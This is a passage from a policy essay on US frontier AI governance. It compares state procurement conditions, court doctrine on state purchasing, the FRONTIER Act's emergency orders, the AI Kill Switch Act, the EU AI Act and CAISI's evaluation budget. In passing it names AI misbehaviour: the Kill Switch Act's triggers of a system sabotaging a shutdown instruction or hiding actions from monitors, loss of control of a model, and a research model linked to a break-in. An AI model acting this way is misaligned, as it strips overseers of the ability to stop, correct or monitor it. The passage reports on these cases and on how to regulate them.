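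These terms address an ordinary buyer's problem. Polsky and Doty mention an agency that could not properly compare bids for translation software because one vendor treated its accuracy figures as a trade secret. They also observe that national governments lead on catastrophic risk while state and local governments deal with everyday uses of AI. A city's FactSheet could show that a chatbot misreads Vietnamese, but it would not show whether the underlying model can help someone attack a power grid.

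Most state contracts require even less. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 3.0 percent dealt with cybersecurity, 5.3 percent with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so a better template adopted now would be slow to reach many suppliers. The federation recommends standard clauses, mandatory fact sheets and closer review of riskier purchases, on the model of San José and Colorado.

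### When a buyer becomes a regulator

States have a legal reason to prefer contracts. Federal law can displace state regulation, but courts generally do not treat a state's ordinary purchasing decisions as regulation. Under this market participant doctrine, a state may choose its suppliers much as a private company would. Three Supreme Court cases mark the limits of the doctrine.

In Wisconsin v. Gould (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The state was punishing companies for breaking a law that Congress had given a federal board to enforce, not trying to get better goods or a lower price. The rule was still a punishment even though the state imposed it through its purchasing.

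In the Boston Harbor case (1993), the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency insist on a labour agreement that ruled out strikes during a harbour clean-up, because a private owner might have wanted the same term for the same reason and the term covered only that job. The D.C. Circuit later contrasted the clean-up with President Clinton's order on strikers.

In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. After Massachusetts passed the law, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them. The Court held that the state law undercut that flexibility, even though it affected only what the state bought.

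These cases apply differently to different parts of California's order. A certification about the product a state hospital will use is close to Boston Harbor. The proposal to exclude companies that courts have found undermined civil liberties is close to Gould, since it would penalise past violations of law that may have nothing to do with the sale. That proposal is safer than Wisconsin's rule only where Congress has not reserved enforcement for a federal body. The review of federal supply chain findings raises a milder version of the question in Crosby, because California would only continue buying from a company that federal agencies avoid.

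The wording of California's AI order might hurt it in court. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* quotes the order describing public purchasing as a powerful tool "to shape market behavior and encourage responsible innovation". A challenger would cite that as an admission that the state means to regulate. A governor who wanted a frontier safety term to survive would do better to justify it in terms of the state's own networks and hospitals.

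If a federal frontier law existed, a state version of the example condition would probably fail on this reasoning, because it would refuse business to a developer over models the state never buys. That resembles Gould more than a harbour contract. Without such a federal law, the condition has much less to conflict with, so states are freest to impose a firm-level condition now, while they can still pass ordinary laws instead.

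Cities face a similar question within their own states. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. These laws don't override the GovAI terms, which concern other matters. If Los Angeles required an audited safety framework from every AI vendor, a judge would have to decide whether the requirement was a purchasing condition or a regulation.

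### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that existing federal law or the Constitution already does.

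The same order asked the president's advisers to draft legislation that would displace conflicting state laws, but with exceptions for certain subjects, including state governments' purchasing and use of AI. This exception suggests where the administration's objections stop, but it gives states little protection. It limits what the advisers may propose and doesn't stop the task force from challenging state purchasing laws. It also covers only laws that are otherwise lawful, so Gould still applies.

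Political pressure can stop a state bill without preemption. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. A purchasing rule that covered only Utah's own suppliers might have avoided that opposition.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. If a court read the bar to cover existing duties, little would remain of the three laws except parts such as whistleblower protection. Technology companies argue that a single rule would spare them from having to follow differing state laws.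 That argument is weaker for frontier developers than for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, because the three frontier laws share a threshold and most of their wording.

On 19 November, Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary that turns the clause into a floor, so state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would survive. The full text had not been published by the end of the month. A floor would remove most of the need for states to fall back on purchasing rules, but courts would have to compare laws that are stricter in different ways. If one law required reports within 72 hours and the other covered more kinds of incident, it would be hard to say which was more protective.

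### Purchasing as a fallback

If Congress passed the original clause and California lost SB 53, the state could ask its suppliers to promise by contract what the law used to require, including a published framework, reports on internal use and notice of incidents. But those terms would look like regulation to a judge, because the state had first imposed the same duties by law and moved them into its contracts after losing that law.

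Narrower purchasing conditions might survive federal preemption. California could require notice of any incident involving a model that its emergency services use, or an audit of that model's safeguards, because a careful private customer might want both. Courts do not assume that Congress meant to stop a state from managing its own affairs unless Congress gives some sign of it. These conditions would protect the state's services and might reveal something about a developer's safety practices, but they would not cover the developer's internal research models, which caused much of the trouble in 2026.

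State contracts are also too small to support much more demanding conditions. There is no good estimate of total state spending on frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median state AI contract at about $1 million, based on a 2023 collection of more than 600 contracts for all kinds of AI. Losing a typical contract would therefore cost a developer about as much as the largest fine for a first violation of the New York law.

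Even under larger assumptions, state spending would be a small share of a developer's revenue. California's budget was $310.8 billion when Polsky and Doty wrote in 2024. If the state spent a thousandth of that on frontier models each year and split it equally among five developers, each would get about $62 million, or 0.09 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. If all 50 states spent $20 million a year each and gave everything to Anthropic, the total would be about 1.5 percent of that revenue.

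City officials have run into the same limit. When Royall led technology testing for San Antonio, her team tried to put responsible-AI requirements into the city's larger purchases. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, says they soon found that one city lacked the market leverage. She proposes cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through a contract that one of them has negotiated. States already buy office supplies and cloud services this way, and a shared contract would at least give a developer one set of terms. The Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing also commits every participant to the same mistakes.

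Pooled buying could most affect smaller vendors that sell mainly to governments, such as makers of benefits software or police cameras. Polsky and Doty expect the most pressure to fall on firms that rely heavily on state and local customers, which frontier developers do not. California has far more influence over those developers because many of them are based and do their research there than because it buys from them, and it can use that influence only by passing laws.

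## What a federal statute would add and what stands in its way

California's frontier law applies to the developers based there, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. Two bills in Congress would give a federal official that power in an emergency. ARI, the group behind the example condition, has since published a blueprint for a law stricter than either bill.

### The FRONTIER Act's duties

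The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
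| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

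The public report resembles the model cards that developers already publish. It covers the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role outsiders played in the assessments. A developer may publish it on the day of release, so officials might not see the results before customers do.

The bill's rules on safety frameworks go further than state law. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer decides what to promise in its framework. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had kept to its framework. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether their frameworks and precautions were good enough.

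A model passes the verifier's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the result, because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten. Suppose a model saves hospitals $5 billion a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected 1,000 deaths a year, valued at $10 million each, cost $10 billion, so the model fails. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $1 billion and the model passes.

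The bill's incident reporting rules are stronger than those in state laws, which count most incidents only if they cause injury or enormous damage. The bill would require a report if someone stole a model's weights or the developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The 72-hour reporting period would begin when the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. GSA's clause starts the period later, at "actual knowledge". OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

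The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but asked for clearer auditing provisions.

### Emergency orders

The bill's main new power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be present or impending, and the harm must be on the same scale as in the state laws.

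The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. He would first have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and reach a decision, and the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

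To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with new findings. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, a court could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional.

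These rules address part of the criticism of the Fable 5 directive, because the Secretary would have to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. But Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long before a judge reviewed it.

A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. In the earlier invented example, where a new model brings in $10 billion a year, 30 days of defiance would lead to up to $300 million in fines and about $800 million in revenue. The fines alone might not deter the developer, but a wilful violation also carries up to ten years in prison, and a court could order the developer to comply.

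One clause could affect the example condition. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the emergency section would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause names the president and covers any action with the effect of "conditioning" a release. A developer refused contracts after its model failed a biological weapons test could argue that the refusal was such an action. Officials could reply that they had measured what the model can do and had made no finding that a catastrophe was imminent. They would probably be right, because the clause depends on the reason for the action, but Congress could remove the doubt by exempting purchasing decisions.

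### A model that fails its test

Suppose CAISI tests a finished model two weeks before its planned release. The model breaks into a simulated company network without help in three of ten attempts, above the published limit of one. It also gives an amateur usable advice on making a pathogen. The developer still wants to release it.

Under the example condition, the developer would lose its eligibility for federal contracts, but it could go ahead with the release.

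The FRONTIER Act would not require anyone outside the company to decide whether the release should go ahead. Sexton makes this criticism of both the bill and the earlier draft, and the bill's text supports it. The developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether to release a model, but the company still makes the decision. The verifier's regular reports cover the company as a whole and may be six months apart. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release if he judged the danger imminent, but each would have to know about the test and choose to act.

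The developer and the Secretary could also dispute whether a danger is "imminent." The developer would argue that a model still on its own servers endangers nobody and that its filters would stop misuse after release. The Secretary would answer that a release two weeks away makes the danger impending. He could also write a narrow order allowing release once specified safeguards were in place. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

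The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help in this case, because its powers are triggered by an incident outside structured testing. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the triggers include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The Homeland Security secretary could then order the company to limit access, disable one capability or shut the model down, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied.

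A company that broke the Act's ordinary rules would face fines of up to $2 million a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an emergency order. The Act covers companies that run their models for outside users, so it would not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. Such a developer also could not switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He offers no evidence of this from AI companies, but the worry is reasonable and applies equally to the pass mark in a purchasing condition.

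ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, comes closest to handling the failed test. It would cover developers that have used 10^26 operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue threshold, so it would also cover a well-funded laboratory without products. Government examiners would test models and inspect the company, in a system modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Each developer's framework would have to state when the developer must stop, and if people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should halt until they settled it.

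ARI would also allow emergency orders, but would bring in the courts much sooner. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

| Instrument | Who could stop the release | How fast | Sanction for releasing anyway | How the developer could challenge it |
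|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example condition | Nobody; the government could only refuse to buy | The developer loses eligibility once it releases without a pass | Loss of federal contracts | Bid protest, or a lawsuit over the president's authority |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | At once, by provisional order | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | Hearing within 30 days of a request; court after a final order |
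| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, until an incident occurs | Not applicable before release | Up to $20 million a day for defying a later order | First, a request to the Homeland Security secretary |
| ARI's blueprint | The framework's own stopping rules; named senior officials in an emergency | At once, for 72 hours | Penalties set under the statute | Expedited court ruling if the government seeks more time |
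| EU AI Act | European Commission | After a request to the developer | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU Court of Justice |

ARI's purchasing proposal is the only one in the table that requires a government decision on every new model before release, and it has the weakest sanction. The bills have stronger sanctions, but these can apply only after an official notices the danger.

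### The European law

The EU AI Act is the main working example of direct regulation. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its model, explain it to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries systemic risk. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

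These duties apply to any developer that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based and whether or not any government buys from it. They generally would not cover a laboratory that releases nothing in Europe, so they probably would not have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue would have been about $138 million for 2025, and would be about $2 billion for a full year at its third-quarter 2026 pace. But the Act lets developers assess their own models and release them without approval, so European law has the same gap that Sexton finds in the FRONTIER Act.

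In the first year the Commission had no power to fine these developers, and their clearest response came through a voluntary code of practice that helps a company show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. By December 2026 the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months, too short a time to tell how strictly it will enforce the rules against a large developer. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

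The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine developers of general-purpose models. That supports the claim that statutes are slow, although legislators added most of the rules on these models during the negotiations.

### Congress after the November elections

Supporters of purchasing conditions assume that Congress will not act soon, which looked right in September 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. The bills came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published in June and then split up. The safety rules in the FRONTIER Act were before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and U.S. House of Representatives records showed no action on them after July. Obernolte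 hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a vote in December.

Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. House Democrats elected Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's main sponsor, to their fourth-ranking post. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

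These majorities can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. President Trump has opposed binding limits and preferred voluntary arrangements, such as early access under his June order and the September accord. Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If every member voted, that would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

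Some Republicans are interested in a federal statute. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members. But on 1 December Lau and colleagues wrote that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would make the bill a floor for state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Each addition would make the bill better at catching the problems of 2026 but could cost it Republican votes.

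The leading developers are less of an obstacle than they might seem, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI's blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) review for the Institute for Security and Technology. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that the large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. None of those measures lets an official stop a release, so the law most likely to pass would do little about the failed test.

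The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will lapse if they do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January.

The annual defence bill is more likely to become law, because Congress passes one every year. In November lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to China, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. Those limits would not cover which AI models agencies buy, but a purchasing condition would still fit in such a bill, since defence bills routinely set rules for Pentagon contracts. It would also have the authority of Congress behind it, which the example condition lacks if a president imposes it alone. Trump could veto the whole bill over one clause, but presidents seldom do this. When he vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, Congress overrode him.

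A purchasing condition doesn't need a vote in Congress, but a government-wide one still needs a willing president. A president who would veto a binding safety law is also unlikely to order agencies to put a similar rule in their contracts. One agency could act alone, as GSA did, but it would have to follow the president's orders. The case for contracts as the easier route is therefore strongest when the president wants safety rules and Congress doesn't. From January the situation will be closer to the reverse, and supporters might do better to ask Congress to put a purchasing condition in a bill that Trump has other reasons to sign.

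A statute could also limit powers that officials already use informally. ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record shows fewer cases than "regularly" suggests, mainly Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the limited first release of GPT-5.6. But if officials can already delay a release by letter or telephone, requiring deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would protect developers as well as the public.

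### CAISI's budget

Both the example condition and a statute with real force need a competent government evaluator. Sexton's figure of $15 million for CAISI's yearly budget comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The $100 million he asks for has support from both parties. The America First Policy Institute also wants that amount, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorised it for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029.

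If five developers each released four models a year, CAISI would have to do 20 evaluations. Its whole budget would provide $750,000 for each evaluation now, or $5 million with the larger budget. The smaller sum would have to cover specialists in hacking and biology, computing time, secure facilities, and repeat tests whenever a developer changed its safeguards.

A staff shortage would cause different problems under each approach. Under the example condition, a developer that wanted to keep its federal contracts would have to wait for its evaluation result, so a slow evaluator would delay releases and face pressure to pass models quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would release models without waiting, and a dangerous model might reach the public before anyone in government had examined it.

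The bill would move some of the cost to developers, who would pay for their own audits and verifiers. But government staff would still have to license the verifiers, review incident reports and prepare the technical case for an emergency order. The bill gives rule-making, licensing and report reviews to the new Under Secretary, and emergency orders to the Commerce Secretary. It does not mention CAISI. The six-monthly assessments would also start late, because the duty begins a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence. If the bill became law in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due that July. Even if the first licence came in the same month, the largest developers would have until July 2028 to hire a verifier. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for verifiers today, so its blueprint has the government do all the examinations at first.

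CAISI also lacks formal authorisation from Congress, so a Commerce Secretary can reshape it at will, as Lutnick did when he renamed it in June 2025. A law that authorised $100 million a year would make the office more secure, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Congress could fund the office without first choosing between contracts and regulation. The $85 million increase is roughly what Anthropic booked every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026.
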